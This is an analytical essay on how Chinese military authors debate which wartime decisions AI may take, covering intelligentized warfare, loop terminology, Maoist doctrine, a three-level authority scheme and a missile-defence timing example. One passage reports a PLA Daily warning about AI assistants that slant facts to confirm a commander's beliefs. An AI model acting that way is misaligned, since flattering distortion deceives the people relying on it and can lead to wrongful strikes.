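# Human judgement and machine action in Chinese military thinking about AI weapons

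## Chinese military writing on AI and how to read it

For about a decade, Chinese officers, military academics and diplomats have written about which decisions in war a machine may take and which should stay with people. Masafumi Iida's *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022) reports that three researchers at China's Academy of Military Science argued in 2019 that this depends on the size of the decision. In their view, a machine may command an air-defence battle, but people must decide when fighting starts and ends. Other Chinese authors draw the line elsewhere, and at least one expects machines to make strategic decisions alone some day. How much weight any of these views carries depends on who wrote the text, for whom, and with what authority.

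The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's armed forces as a whole, including the navy, air force and missile force. It answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, the top military command. Xi Jinping chairs the commission and is also head of the Party and president of the country (Xinhua, *Xi stresses enhancing political loyalty in military to advance defense modernization*, 2026). *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'* (Christian Wirth, 2025) describes decision-making power as concentrated in Xi's hands as chairman. Even a brief statement from Xi about AI therefore carries more authority than anything an officer publishes.

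### Mechanized, informatized and intelligentized warfare

Chinese military writers classify modern war by its main technology. Mechanized war relies on material and energy, using tanks, ships and aircraft to destroy people and equipment. Informatized war adds information, using networks to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. In this kind of war, one side can win by paralysing the other's chain of command, for instance with a cyberattack. The third form is intelligentized warfare (智能化战争). Li Shijiang and colleagues at the PLA's National Defense University define it, in Iida's translation, as a "form of warfare that is supported primarily by AI technologies and methods". Li Minghai, at the same university, defines it more broadly to also include networked devices of every kind and the "cognitive domain", roughly what enemy leaders and commanders perceive and believe.

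A tank crew illustrates the difference between mechanized, informatized and intelligentized war. The war is mechanized if the crew fights with what it sees through its own sights, and informatized if the crew also has a live map of every friendly and hostile vehicle. It starts to become intelligentized when software uses the map to propose or pick the vehicle to attack.

The stages overlap, as Sam Bresnick (2024) points out in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. China's army was at all three stages in 2019, when the government conceded that the PLA had not finished mechanizing but urged it to speed up work on AI.

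Writers disagree about how sharply intelligentized war breaks with informatized war. Li Shijiang's group compares AI with gunpowder and the steam engine. Two writers from the PLA's infantry college call intelligentized war the highest form of informatized war. Major General Wang Kebin had earlier described intelligentization as the last of three steps within China's "information revolution", after digitalization and networking, as Elsa Kania recounts in The Strategy Bridge's *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare* (2017). Iida traces the disagreement to different forecasts. The coming form of war looks wholly new if AI soon matches or passes human intelligence, but looks like a continuation of the current one if AI remains an aid to human thought. The forecast also matters for the question of who decides, because someone who expects AI to stay an assistant has little reason to worry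 about commanders who cannot keep up with it.

The early debate drew more on a game of Go than on any battle. In the spring of 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The journal *China Military Science* soon published a summary of a workshop on what the match meant for military command. Writing in The Strategy Bridge a year later, Kania thought the match had convinced influential PLA strategists that AI could play an integral part in wartime decisions, but judged that the PLA itself was still speculating and running early experiments.

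### The official milestones

The leadership took up the idea at the Party congress of October 2017. Xi told the PLA to speed up intelligentization, to basically complete mechanization by 2020 and modernization by 2035, and to build "world-class" forces by the middle of the century.

The State Council Information Office's defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era* (July 2019), described war as evolving towards its informatized form and added that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". This cautious wording places AI-led war in the near future and leaves informatized war as the kind to prepare for now. The five-year plan for 2021–2025 then directed the military to develop all three stages together. In his report to the 2022 Party congress, Xi called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces.

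The most recent statement is Xi's speech on 30 July 2026 at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body. In Xinhua's English version, *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), he called for more military use of unmanned and intelligent technology and for work on the "network information system" to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". In the Chinese version, *强化政治引领 深化创新发展 高质量推进国防和军队现代化* (2026), the word for "intelligent" in that last phrase is 智能化, the same adjective as in "intelligentized warfare". Both versions include "gradually" (逐步), so the system was still to be built nine years after the 2017 congress.

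AI takes up one sentence of that readout. Xi spent far more words on the Party's absolute leadership over the army and on corruption, and there is nothing in the text about which decisions a machine may take. Bresnick found in 2024 that the PLA had published no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, and calls the existing definitions "purposefully vague". Much of the debate about people and machines therefore has to come from less authoritative texts.

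### Loops and levels

Two sets of terms recur in those texts. The first comes from the American colonel John Boyd, who described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. A ship's crew detects an object (observe), identifies it as an incoming missile (orient), chooses to shoot it down (decide) and fires (act). The side that completes the cycle faster changes the situation while its opponent is still trying to understand the old one. PLA authors know the idea well and return to it often, according to Kania's article in The Strategy Bridge. Bresnick finds that Chinese strategists expect AI to shorten the cycle.

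A related vocabulary describes where a person stands in relation to it:

- With a human **in the loop**, nothing happens without approval: a drone finds a vehicle, and an operator must authorise the strike.
- With a human **on the loop**, the machine acts by itself under supervision: an air-defence system fires at incoming missiles while an officer watches and can stop it.
- With a human **out of the loop**, nobody takes part once the system is running: a munition searches an area and attacks whatever fits its target description.

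Labels such as "on the loop" describe a person's position in the decision but not how much the person understands or how much time they have. An officer who can stop a launch is "on the loop" whether they have two seconds or ten minutes to do it.

The other set of terms sorts decisions by scale. A tactical decision might be whether to shoot at a particular aircraft. A campaign decision, which Western armies usually call operational, might be which airfields to attack over the coming week and with which units. A strategic decision is whether to go to war or to stop. In Iida's account, Yuan Yun and two other Academy of Military Science researchers give machines a central part in tactical decisions, a partial one in campaigns and only a supporting one in strategy. A phrase such as "people keep the decision" is therefore unclear unless the writer names the level, because it could describe a general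 who decides to go to war and leaves every shot to software.

### Which texts carry authority

Leaders' speeches and government white papers, which rank highest, are good evidence of what the leadership wants and what it wants others to hear. Politburo study sessions can signal which issues senior leaders consider important, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) observes in its introduction to an earlier session's readout. But outsiders get a news agency's summary, not a transcript. The white paper is also written for foreign readers, and one of its stated aims is to help the international community understand China's military. Neither speeches nor white papers can prove that a weapon exists or works, or that a unit has changed how it fights.

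The Central Military Commission's "military strategic guidelines" underlie these documents and are more important. They serve as China's actual military strategy, but the commission has not made them public in recent years. Other Chinese doctrine is also hard to obtain, and much of the blame lies with the PLA itself, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an American defence site.

The textbooks come next, and the most important is *Science of Military Strategy*. China's National Defense University published the current revision in August 2020 to teach senior officers how to plan and run a war. Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University compared it with the 2017 version in *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* (Jamestown Foundation, 2021). A lieutenant general led the drafting team, and one to three specialists wrote each chapter. They had probably seen classified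 material, perhaps including the guidelines. In their postscript, they give the shift from informatized to intelligentized war as one reason for the revision. Most chapters on the individual services now list intelligentization among the capabilities to develop, and the navy chapter has a rewritten passage on "intelligentized equipment".

Wuthnow reads the book as teaching material for officers, not doctrine in itself, and sees no fundamental rethinking of strategy in the 2020 revision. Peyton Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, goes further and calls the book a "decisive doctrinal turn" that makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. Wuthnow's reading fits the text better. The chapter on war planning describes the intelligentized features of "informatized local wars" as becoming more apparent, so the basic category is still informatized war, with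 AI as a growing part of it. The book is strong evidence of what the PLA teaches its senior officers, but much weaker evidence of what a missile battery's crew may leave to software.

The published record is even thinner for that lower level. According to the Jamestown Foundation article, the standard text on campaigns, *Science of Campaigns*, was last revised in 2006, a decade before AlphaGo. Much of what outsiders most want to know, such as who assigns targets and who may override the machine, belongs at the campaign and tactical levels.

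*PLA Daily*, published since 1956, is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, so its theory articles have passed editors who work for the high command. The articles are authorised opinions but do not have the force of orders. In January 2019 Li Minghai wrote in the newspaper that advances in neural networks could one day allow strategic decisions entirely without human involvement. In April Yuan Yun and colleagues wrote there that people must keep the final say at the strategic level even if AI improves rapidly. The two articles cannot both be policy, but they show that in 2019 an officer could defend either view in print and that the editors saw no need to settle the matter.

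Peter Mattis, in *Observations on PLA Studies* (2015), gives a good reason to read such articles anyway. An army that wants to run fast, closely coordinated operations needs professional discussion of equipment and tactics, which can only take place in the open. Mattis advises checking each author's post and institution before giving an article any weight. The Diplomat's *PLA Watching* (2019) distinguishes official mouthpieces such as Xinhua and *People's Daily* from tabloids such as *Global Times*, which have more leeway and less credibility. It also warns that a story in state media does not officially confirm that a project exists.

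Academic journals are less authoritative but can be franker. Bresnick closely studied 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of them, defence-industry engineers and researchers 16, and academics at universities without PLA ties 12; most of the rest gave no affiliation. Bresnick thinks the authors are unlikely to have set out to mislead, because they were writing for other Chinese specialists. Still, many had no access to secret programmes, and those who did may not have been free to write about them. Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, so Bresnick treats a recommendation (such as "develop better sensors") as a sign of a present weakness. This is sensible, but it is still a guess about what an author left unsaid. Censors can also remove whole publications, and the remaining articles then suggest more agreement than there was among their authors.

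Diplomatic papers are hard to place in this ranking. They are first-rate evidence of China's position in negotiations on autonomous weapons, since the government submits them in its own name. But they are poor evidence of the PLA's plans, because diplomats write them for other governments, and a state can define autonomous weapons in a way that leaves it free to build what it wants.

None of these texts can substitute for evidence of what the PLA does in practice. When Iida wrote, there were no visible signs of new units or deployments designed for intelligentized war, although the 2019 National Day parade had included unmanned systems. Two years later, Bresnick cited procurement research that found the PLA was buying AI for intelligence analysis, logistics, navigation and target recognition. Such purchases are better evidence of practice than essays are, but they don't show who may approve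 a strike.

### Foreign armies and unstable words

Chinese authors often write about foreign militaries rather than their own. Early PLA thinking on AI drew heavily on American programmes. One favourite was Deep Green, a project of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA to forecast the results of a commander's options during a battle. Coverage of foreign militaries, mostly the American one, was still common enough for Bresnick to give it its own category. A Chinese article about an American command system shows that Chinese officers are studying it, but not that the PLA is building one like it. Mattis, in an article that Strategic Study India reposted in 2015, adds that PLA authors often do not mark which capabilities or doctrines already exist, so a sentence in the present tense may describe something the PLA only hopes to have.

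Iida found no fixed Chinese term for decisions that people and AI make together. The terms in use included "joint decision making" (人机共同决策), "mixed decisions" (人机混合决定) and "joint decisions" (人机共同决定). Iida takes this variation as a sign that the PLA had reached no consensus, though loose writing could also explain some of it. A search for only one of these phrases will miss much of the debate.

English translations of the same Chinese text can differ in meaning. The official English of the 2019 white paper has "intelligent warfare", while the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"* renders the same words as "intelligentized", which is closer because the Chinese suffix 化 marks a process. The Jamestown version also has war "accelerating in its evolution", where the official English has it only evolving. Translations of the July 2026 speech differ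 too. In Reuters' *China's Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports* (2026), Xi asks for deeper use of "cyber-information systems", while Xinhua's English has "network information system" for the same phrase, 网络信息体系. A reader who sees only the Reuters version may think of hackers, with no reason to suspect that the phrase could refer to the data links between a radar and a missile, as Xinhua's version suggests.

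## The claim that people decide wars

Many Chinese authors who want people to stay in command of AI weapons appeal to the old doctrine that people, not weapons, decide wars. Mao Zedong set it out in *On Protracted War* (1938), ten months into the war with Japan, when China was losing ground to a much better equipped army. His opponents held that China could not win until its military and economic power at least equalled Japan's, and they thought it impossible for China to reach that level. Mao called this the theory that "weapons decide everything" and replied that weapons are an important factor, but "it is people, not things, that are decisive".

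The reply rests on an argument about political support. Guns and factories do nothing unless people use them, and in Mao's account a small minority in Japan had to coerce the rest into using them. Over a long war, discontent at home and falling morale would weaken Japan, while popular support and foreign help would strengthen China. "People" here means whole populations and their morale. Mao then turns to commanders, arguing that military, economic and geographical conditions only make victory possible, and that the way people direct and fight the war decides whether they win. He called this capacity "man's conscious dynamic role" and thought it set human beings apart from everything else. He did not believe that willpower alone wins wars, and in the same text he attacks those who expected a quick victory because they had forgotten how strong Japan was.

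This argument does not address who should approve a shot, which was hardly a question when a soldier pulled every trigger. Autonomous weapons also weaken its premise, which Mao put as military power being "necessarily wielded by people". If that is true, a government that fights an unpopular war has to worry about the people who wield its power, but enough unmanned weapons would reduce that worry. In *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) suggest that wide use of AI could cause a similar problem for the PLA itself by reducing the value of political indoctrination and fighting spirit, which it has traditionally counted among its advantages.

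The doctrine is still current. In *PLA Daily* (2023), Xia Chengxiao and Zhang Hongmei repeated that people, not things, are the main factor in victory. On the same page, Peng Hai and two co-authors expected "intelligent staff" software to replace large staffs of officers, and wanted tactical units to choose tasks and organise themselves.

In October 2026 the newspaper published a more practical version of the doctrine, *军规先于算法* (2026), or "Military rules come before algorithms". It holds that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through organisation, tactics and command, not through technology alone. France's defeat in 1940 supports this, since France had at least as many tanks as Germany and lost within weeks. But this means that an army has to learn how to use a new technology, and it could learn to use AI by handing decisions over to it. A month later, *PLA Daily*'s *浅析AI赋能机理*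 (2026) emphasised the technology, describing it as changing how wars are won in unprecedented ways.

One can also hold that people are irreplaceable in command without being a Marxist. Writing in *Leadership*, Huitt (2025), a US Army lieutenant colonel, takes this position on command decisions.

### What CNA found in 52 articles

Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey is the best overview of how Chinese authors apply the doctrine to AI. They collected 52 articles from six outlets with ties to the Party, the government or the PLA. The articles were published between 18 October 2017, the day Xi called for faster military intelligentization, and 1 December 2020. *PLA Daily* supplied 69 per cent of them, and authors from the Academy of Military Science wrote more than a quarter.

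Human–machine teaming, in which people and machines share the work of deciding or fighting, is a theme in 34 of the 52 articles (65 per cent). Most authors want people to remain the dominant partner, especially in strategy, while a minority expect machines to replace them eventually. The 65 per cent includes every article with the theme, whatever view its author takes, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan don't give separate figures for the two views.

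The two camps also overlap. The study's notes cite articles by Li Minghai, Chai Shan and He Lei twice each, once for the view that people are irreplaceable and once for the view that machines will take over. It seems more likely that these writers use "people decide" in a sense that leaves much of the deciding to machines than that they contradict themselves.

The survey ends two years before ChatGPT appeared, but the newspaper's line has changed little since. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, calls this line a promise that the newspaper has made for years and may no longer be able to keep.

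### The arguments for human dominance

Pollpeter and Kerrigan find three main arguments among the majority. One, made by Shi Xiaogang and He Lei among others, is that however advanced a weapon becomes, people still have to invent, design, produce and manage it, and so are responsible for everything it achieves. An article in *PLA Daily* (2021) similarly describes combat with AI as the ultimate contest of human intelligence.

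The argument supports human control only if whoever makes a weapon also decides what it does, which is doubtful. An engineer who trains software on thousands of pictures of tanks does not choose which vehicle it will fire at three years later, and often could not predict it. Even if makers did decide what their weapons do, the decisions would belong to engineers, which is probably not what officers have in mind when they use the argument.

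Li Dapeng and Ma Rongsheng argue instead from the purpose of war. They say that war is a conflict between people and that a side wins by influencing a human enemy, so someone has to understand what the enemy's leaders fear and what they would accept. They are right about war, but it doesn't follow that a person must do the influencing. Several authors in the same survey expect future systems to analyse an enemy's behaviour and determination in real time. The argument has little bearing on tactical choices such as which radar to bomb next. It works best at the strategic level, since only people can say what they want the enemy to concede and when they have got enough.

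The most popular argument is that people are more creative than machines. Li Xu and others treat war as both a science and an art. Machines are good at the science because they are precise and calculate quickly. People are better at the art, which consists of surprising the enemy, seizing chances as they appear and acting unpredictably. Command software should therefore supply information and prepare contingency plans, leaving the rest to commanders. As proof, Li Xu cites the PLA's own past, when flexible tactics let a weaker army beat stronger ones, something that "cannot be imitated and created by intelligent machines". Li Xu adds that every weapon has an Achilles heel, and that finding the one in an enemy's AI takes human ingenuity.

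Unlike the other two arguments, this one could become false if software improves. Wars will still be meant to influence people, whatever AI can do. But whether machines can match a commander's inventiveness is a factual question, and the answer can change from year to year.

### Self-awareness and accountability

On 31 December 2024, *PLA Daily* published an article that repeats the point about creativity and adds two others. The South China Morning Post reported on it in *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, which Malaysia's The Star also carried. According to the *PLA Daily* article, AI cannot replace human decision-makers because it lacks self-awareness. It cannot reflect on what it has done, whereas a commander can refine a plan as circumstances change, and it cannot take responsibility for its decisions.

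The point about reflection confuses self-correction with self-awareness. A program can check its plan against new reports and correct its mistakes without being aware of itself. If the worry is that machines cannot correct themselves, better software can address it. If the worry is instead that they lack self-awareness, the article would have to explain why writing a battle plan requires it.

Accountability is a stronger ground because it doesn't depend on how good the machine is. A court martial can try a general who orders an attack on a hospital, but it can't try a program, even one that plans better than any general. But this leaves open how closely the general must supervise. An officer can answer for sending out a weapon without having approved each thing it hit, much as the owner of a dangerous dog answers for its bites. Holding the officer responsible is unfair, however, if the officer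 had no way of knowing what the weapon might do.

As an example of accountability, the article says that even autonomous missile defence typically relies on operators for the final decision. But air defence was the case in which the Academy of Military Science researchers writing in 2019 would let a machine command.

### Three meanings of "decisive"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "decisive", which for an AI weapon can mean at least three things: that people build the system, that they set its goals, or that they approve each strike.

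Suppose an officer marks out a ten-kilometre square around a coast road and orders a drone to destroy any mobile missile launcher it finds there in the next two hours. Engineers have trained the drone's software on pictures of launchers. The drone finds six trucks, classifies one as a launcher and fires without anyone having looked at the image.

People built this system and decided how closely a truck must resemble a launcher for the system to treat it as one. The officer set its goals by choosing the kind of target, the place and the time. But nobody approved the strike, so if the truck was a mobile crane, nobody had a chance to notice. An author can therefore accurately write that people remain decisive in the use of this drone, and a critic can also accurately call it a weapon without human control.

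The Chinese texts shift between these meanings. The December 2024 article favours a model in which "humans plan and AI executes". The drone fits this model, because the officer planned and the machine carried out the plan. The article also favours a structure in which machines analyse data and suggest actions while "final decisions rest with human commanders". The drone violates this if a final decision includes the choice of a target. The officer with the drone does meet Li Xu's strict-sounding requirement that commanders at all levels personally decide when to begin operations and issue the combat orders.

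The image of future war that Iida found in PLA writing mostly concerns goals. In this image, unmanned systems do the fighting while people withdraw from the front to the rear, where they decide strategy and command campaigns. They would have very little power over a particular shot, even though they have great power over the war as a whole.

Requiring an officer to approve each strike does not guarantee that human judgement decides it either. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reported that *PLA Daily* warned in June 2026 of a "severe threat" from AI models that alter facts to suit their users' biases. If the officer already believes that launchers are hiding along the coast road, and an AI assistant slants its description of the truck to match, the officer will approve the strike and feel confirmed in that belief. The officer will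 have formally made the decision but contributed almost no judgement to it.

### Which people?

The Chinese philosopher of technology Jia Yushu (2020) asks who the "people" are in the doctrine that people decide wars, and considers the possible answers, in *现代化战争中的人和装备*, an essay on people and equipment in modern war.

Those who operate the equipment could decide a battle in the age of swords, when a master might win with bare hands, but in the age of AI they are the first soldiers to become redundant. Those who develop the equipment put more and more knowledge into it but take no part in the fighting. Those who own it can raise armies and start wars, so they have the best claim to be the people who decide them. But every war sets one group of owners against another and only one side wins, so the result depends on the equipment that both sides have. Jia concludes that "people" in the doctrine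 refers to nobody in particular, and complains of a Chinese habit of treating principles as sacred dogma instead of as a method of reasoning.

Jia's own view is close to the one Mao attacked. Jia argues that Guan Yu, a third-century general who carries a huge curved blade in legend, would have dropped it at once for a machine gun. The gun is better because it draws on more human knowledge, from people of every country and period. Jia sees weapons as human reason in physical form, and says the real opposite of faith in weapons is faith in willpower, which Jia compares to throwing eggs at rocks. In Jia's view, equipment is now changing from a thing that people handle into an actor in its own right, and soldiers will become fewer and will design wars more than fight them.

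The question "which people?" is a good one, and the writers in CNA's survey seldom answer it. The case against the owners is weaker. If one side's leaders cannot decide a war because they have an opponent, neither can that side's equipment. Jia rejects the assumption that the decisive people are soldiers but leaves part of the doctrine standing, because a weapon made of human knowledge is still built by people.

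Jia's essay shows that an academic in China could call a famous line of Mao's a dogma in print. It is not evidence of opinion inside the PLA, because Jia works at a civilian university and published in a journal of engineering studies.

### Fog and creativity in 2026

In 2018, Liu Shucai defended a role for human judgement without relying on Mao. Liu started from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who described war as a realm of uncertainty, where commanders act on reports that are often late, contradictory or false. Later writers call this the fog of war. Liu argued that AI changes the fog but does not remove it.

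Some writers in CNA's survey are more hopeful, and think that the side with better algorithms can dispel the fog that comes from processing data too slowly. Both views can be right, because faster software helps when there are too many accurate reports to read, but helps less when the enemy has planted false ones. The survey also includes writers who expect attacks on data to become more common and warn that AI copes badly with corrupted data. A drone may fire at a decoy, for example, without its operators knowing.

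The persistent fog of war is a reason to distrust confident machine outputs, but people have to work with the same poor information. The fog is a reason to prefer human judgement only if people are better than machines at acting on that information, so the argument again depends on human creativity and flexibility.

The argument from creativity rests on the claim that machines cannot be original, which is false as a general claim about AI in 2026. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), two civilian scholars of international relations, described the AI of the time as in essence a tool that processes data according to explicit rules. *PLA Daily* similarly wrote in December 2024 that AI works within predefined algorithmic boundaries and often lacks originality. These descriptions fit older programs, in which programmers wrote out every rule, but they fit neural networks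 poorly, because programmers write the training procedure and the network's behaviour comes from data and practice. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that no programmer had put in, and that professional commentators first took for a mistake and later admired.

AI is now being applied to military planning too. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) discusses COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates several courses of action for a commander. A course of action outlines how to carry out a mission, including the units, routes and timing. Working out alternatives is a large part of a staff officer's job.

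China's National University of Defense Technology has tested a "digital chief of staff" against five experienced officers in a simulated amphibious landing. *Китайский военный ИИ во время испытаний превзошел реальных командиров* (Ageev, 2026) reports that the system let human commanders act 43 per cent faster than before, while the Libyan news site Ean Libya reports that the machine itself decided 43 per cent faster than the officers. Both put its accuracy above 90 per cent under jamming. If so, it handles one kind of battlefield uncertainty well. But accuracy can only be measured against answers that are already known, so the test is better evidence of speed and steadiness than of invention.

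The argument still holds in a narrower form, which is that war makes it hard to learn and to test what has been learned. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that commercial AI succeeds under favourable institutional conditions that war may not provide. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and AlphaGo could practise against itself millions of times. Wars are few, the enemy changes the rules, and it may take months to find out whether a plan was good. A simulation can test a new plan only against the enemy its designers imagined. The difficulty in 2026 therefore lies more in judging a machine's plan than in getting the machine to invent one.

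Commanders have the same difficulty, however. Xia and Zhang concede in *PLA Daily* that armies get less practice at war in peacetime, and the PLA last fought a large war in 1979. Its officers learn mostly from exercises, history and simulations, much of which a machine can study too. Officers may still judge an untested plan better than a machine can, since they know more about politics, fear and their own troops. That seems plausible for now, but someone would have to test it rather than appeal to the art of war.

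The formula of December 2024 reserved planning for people, but some senior officers no longer hold to that. Sizov (2026), in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*, reports on an article in *China Military Science* by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University. Zhu wants algorithms to produce the optimal plans and AI to automate decisions in real time.

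## Dividing decisions between commanders and machines

Chinese writers use the term human–machine collaboration (人机协同) for a middle course between a general who approves every plan and Zhu Xiaoqian's automated decisions. In command, it means that officers and software share the work of deciding. Suppose a commander must stop an armoured column from crossing a river with four bridges. With ordinary decision support, the software shows the traffic on each bridge and the commander decides what to do. With full delegation, the commander tells the software to stop the column, and it picks the bridges, assigns the aircraft and sends the strike orders. In a collaboration, the software might propose bombing two bridges, the commander might spare one because refugees are using it, and the software would then revise the plan and time the strikes.

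A system can be autonomous in one of these tasks and not in the others. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, warn against the common mistake of calling a whole system autonomous because some of its functions are. The software in the example may time the strikes without a human check while the commander still decides what to bomb.

Chinese authors use "collaboration" for two arrangements. In a joint decision, commander and machine work on the same question, as they did over the bridges. The risk is that the person contributes almost nothing. In a division of authority, people and machines each make some decisions alone, and a machine may be left with a decision that a person should have made.

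### Qian Xuesen's workshop hall

Joint decisions by people and machines have a Chinese precedent older than the PLA's interest in AI. Late in life, Qian Xuesen, a founder of China's missile programme, turned to studying what he called open complex giant systems. A national economy is one, because it has a vast number of parts of many kinds and constantly exchanges goods, people and information with the outside world. Nobody can write equations for the whole of it, and experts' hunches about it conflict.

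Qian, Yu Jingyuan and Dai Ruwei published their answer, a method they called metasynthesis, in 1990, according to *Hall for Workshop of Metasynthetic Engineering* (Wang, Zheng and Liu, 2021). (Some accounts date the idea to the late 1980s.) *Some developments in the studies of Meta-Synthesis system approach* (Gu and Tang, 2003) explains that the method pools the knowledge of different kinds of experts and combines it with quantitative methods. On food subsidies, for example, economists might begin by judging what a price rise would do. Modellers would turn that judgement into numbers and run them through a computer. The economists would then look at the result, object to parts of it and have the model changed. A research institute of China's space industry combined people and computers in a similar way to study price subsidies and wages.

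The method later grew into a "hall for workshop of metasynthetic engineering", roughly a seminar room that links experts, data and computers. People stay at the centre of it, with the experts choosing what the computer calculates and judging whether to believe the answer.

The idea did reach the PLA. Wang and colleagues list a team under Hu Xiaofeng at the National Defense University that designed a version for military strategic decisions. The English abstract of *On Qian Xuesen's Theory of Metasynthetic Wisdom* (2002) even uses similar vocabulary, "man-computer synergetic thinking system." But similar words don't prove that the officers who wrote about AI after 2016 got the idea from Qian, and Iida's survey of their debate does not mention him, so it seems safer to call him a precedent than a source. Textbooks have begun to give Qian's work its own chapter in the history of Chinese AI,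 but *Between the Human and the Machinic* (2025) cautions against taking his place in that history for granted.

The workshop hall also depends on having time. Experts can take weeks to debate grain prices, and people can easily lead at that speed. Qian's method therefore suits a general staff planning a blockade much better than the crew of a ship under attack.

### From tool to partner

Xu Chunlei, Yang Wenzhe and Hu Jianwen took the idea of joint decisions much further in *PLA Daily* in January 2020. In Iida's summary, they describe the command systems of informatized war as "external tools of the human brain", which collect, process and pass on information so that a commander can decide. In intelligentized war, they expect AI to take part in every stage of command, making the system an "extension of the human brain". They call the merged whole a "command brain" (指挥大脑).

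The phrase is probably a metaphor, not a plan for brain implants, but it describes a real change. An officer can put down a tool or ignore an adviser, but would find it much harder to distrust their own perception, much of which a command brain would supply. If software has already sorted the reports, grouped them into enemy units and marked the dangerous ones, much of the judging is done before the commander looks at the map.

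Xu and Yang apparently did not think this would end human command. A week earlier, they and Fu Wanjuan had published a companion article on the features of war that AI would not change. Iida counts it among the texts that stress the human role. An article in *PLA Daily* (2019) reconciles the two positions with a version of the argument that weapons are human work. It argues that smart weapons do not reduce the role of people, because people have transferred some of their own functions to the weapons. But the commander no longer performs those functions during the battle.

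Like Li Xu, Li Minghai, who also forecast decisions made without people, leaves the art of command to people and the calculation to machines. Li Minghai adds a "cloud brain", a network that would link scattered units and serve as an information and command centre. After a cyberattack, it could reconnect itself and continue making decisions. This would appeal to an army that expects an enemy to strike its headquarters, but the cloud brain would also continue making decisions after losing contact with the commander, unless its designers prevented that.

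Writing in *China National Defense Daily* in 2019, Dong Jianmin argued that human brains and senses cannot keep up with the volume of battlefield information, so a commander who relies on them alone decides too late. Dong therefore wanted a system that prompts the commander to decide, based on its latest analysis. Ordinary decision support responds to the commander's queries, but a system that starts the process itself also influences what the commander thinks about and when.

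In July 2019 Zhao Xiangang and You Bitao described this trend as a coming change in the relation between people and machines, from master and servant to partners who complement each other. They were thinking more of combat units than of headquarters, and expected unmanned forces to do most of the fighting, usually alongside crewed forces but sometimes alone.

If a machine is called a "partner" rather than a servant, acting without orders may be seen as welcome initiative instead of disobedience. But partners normally share the blame too, which a program cannot do.

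### A scheme with three levels

Yuan Yun, Gao Dongming and Zhang Yujun of the Academy of Military Science preferred to divide authority between commanders and machines. Their April 2019 article discusses "autonomous decision-making" in command. Its title begins "Also discuss" (也谈), a common way for Chinese authors to join an existing debate. Iida reports their scheme in enough detail to describe each level.

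| Level | Decisions at this level | Who should have authority |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Choosing targets and permitting attacks, especially in air, missile and network defence | Machines, with exceptions |
| Campaign | Planning operations, assigning tasks, selecting targets, allocating resources | People, with a partial transfer to machines |
| Strategic | Personnel, when to start and end fighting, weapons that can kill on a large scale | People, with AI only assisting |

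The reasons for this division differ by level. In tactics, machines react so much faster than people that Yuan's group regards slow human command as a cause of failure. In campaigns, AI would save staff work and time. In strategy, people keep the final say however good AI becomes.

Yuan and colleagues evidently think that something besides performance counts. Otherwise their position would be inconsistent, because the argument for handing over an air-defence battle would also justify letting a good enough machine start a war. Iida does not report what else counts, but the exceptions they make offer a clue. Even in a tactical fight, they want people to command directly if the case is politically sensitive, has a special purpose or takes place in a complex environment.

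The levels therefore seem to stand in for how much time there is to decide and how much political damage a mistake could do. Usually, more urgent decisions carry less political risk. A decision about one incoming missile is urgent but has limited consequences, while a decision about going to war has enormous consequences but normally allows days of discussion. The scheme works less well when a decision is both urgent and politically dangerous.

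Like Yuan's group, most authors in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey wanted people to have only limited control over machines at the tactical level. But an article in *PLA Daily* (2020) warned that as armies use AI more widely, human supervision might weaken greatly or even disappear at every level, from tactics up to strategic decisions. The concern is reasonable, because a leader whose campaign staff receives a new machine-made plan every few minutes will be under pressure to approve the strategic steps at a similar pace.

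### A missile 50 seconds away

Much of the case for machine authority in missile defence rests on how little time there is to respond. In a hypothetical example, a ship's radar detects a missile 35 kilometres away, flying just above the waves at 700 metres a second. The missile will arrive in 35,000 ÷ 700 = 50 seconds.

If an approval takes 20 seconds, the air-defence officer and then the captain can each consider the shot, which takes 40 seconds. The missile is then seven kilometres away, and the interceptor has ten seconds to launch and hit it, which is tight but possible. If ten missiles arrive together and the officer approves each interception separately, the approvals take 200 seconds, so eight of the missiles arrive before the officer approves their interception.

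In Yuan and colleagues' scheme, the machine would command this battle. It could assign an interceptor to each missile within a second or two, without needing an officer's approval. Against ten missiles, this is clearly better than requiring ten separate approvals.

An officer could also cover all ten missiles with one 20-second approval, by confirming that an attack is under way and releasing the system against everything arriving from that direction at that speed. A radar aircraft that detected the missiles at 140 kilometres would give the ship another 150 seconds. The ship does not have time for a separate approval of each shot, but it may have time for one human decision about the attack as a whole. Iida's summary of the scheme does not distinguish between a machine that opens fire by itself and one that an officer has released for the next minute, a difference that matters a great deal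 to anyone who wants people in command.

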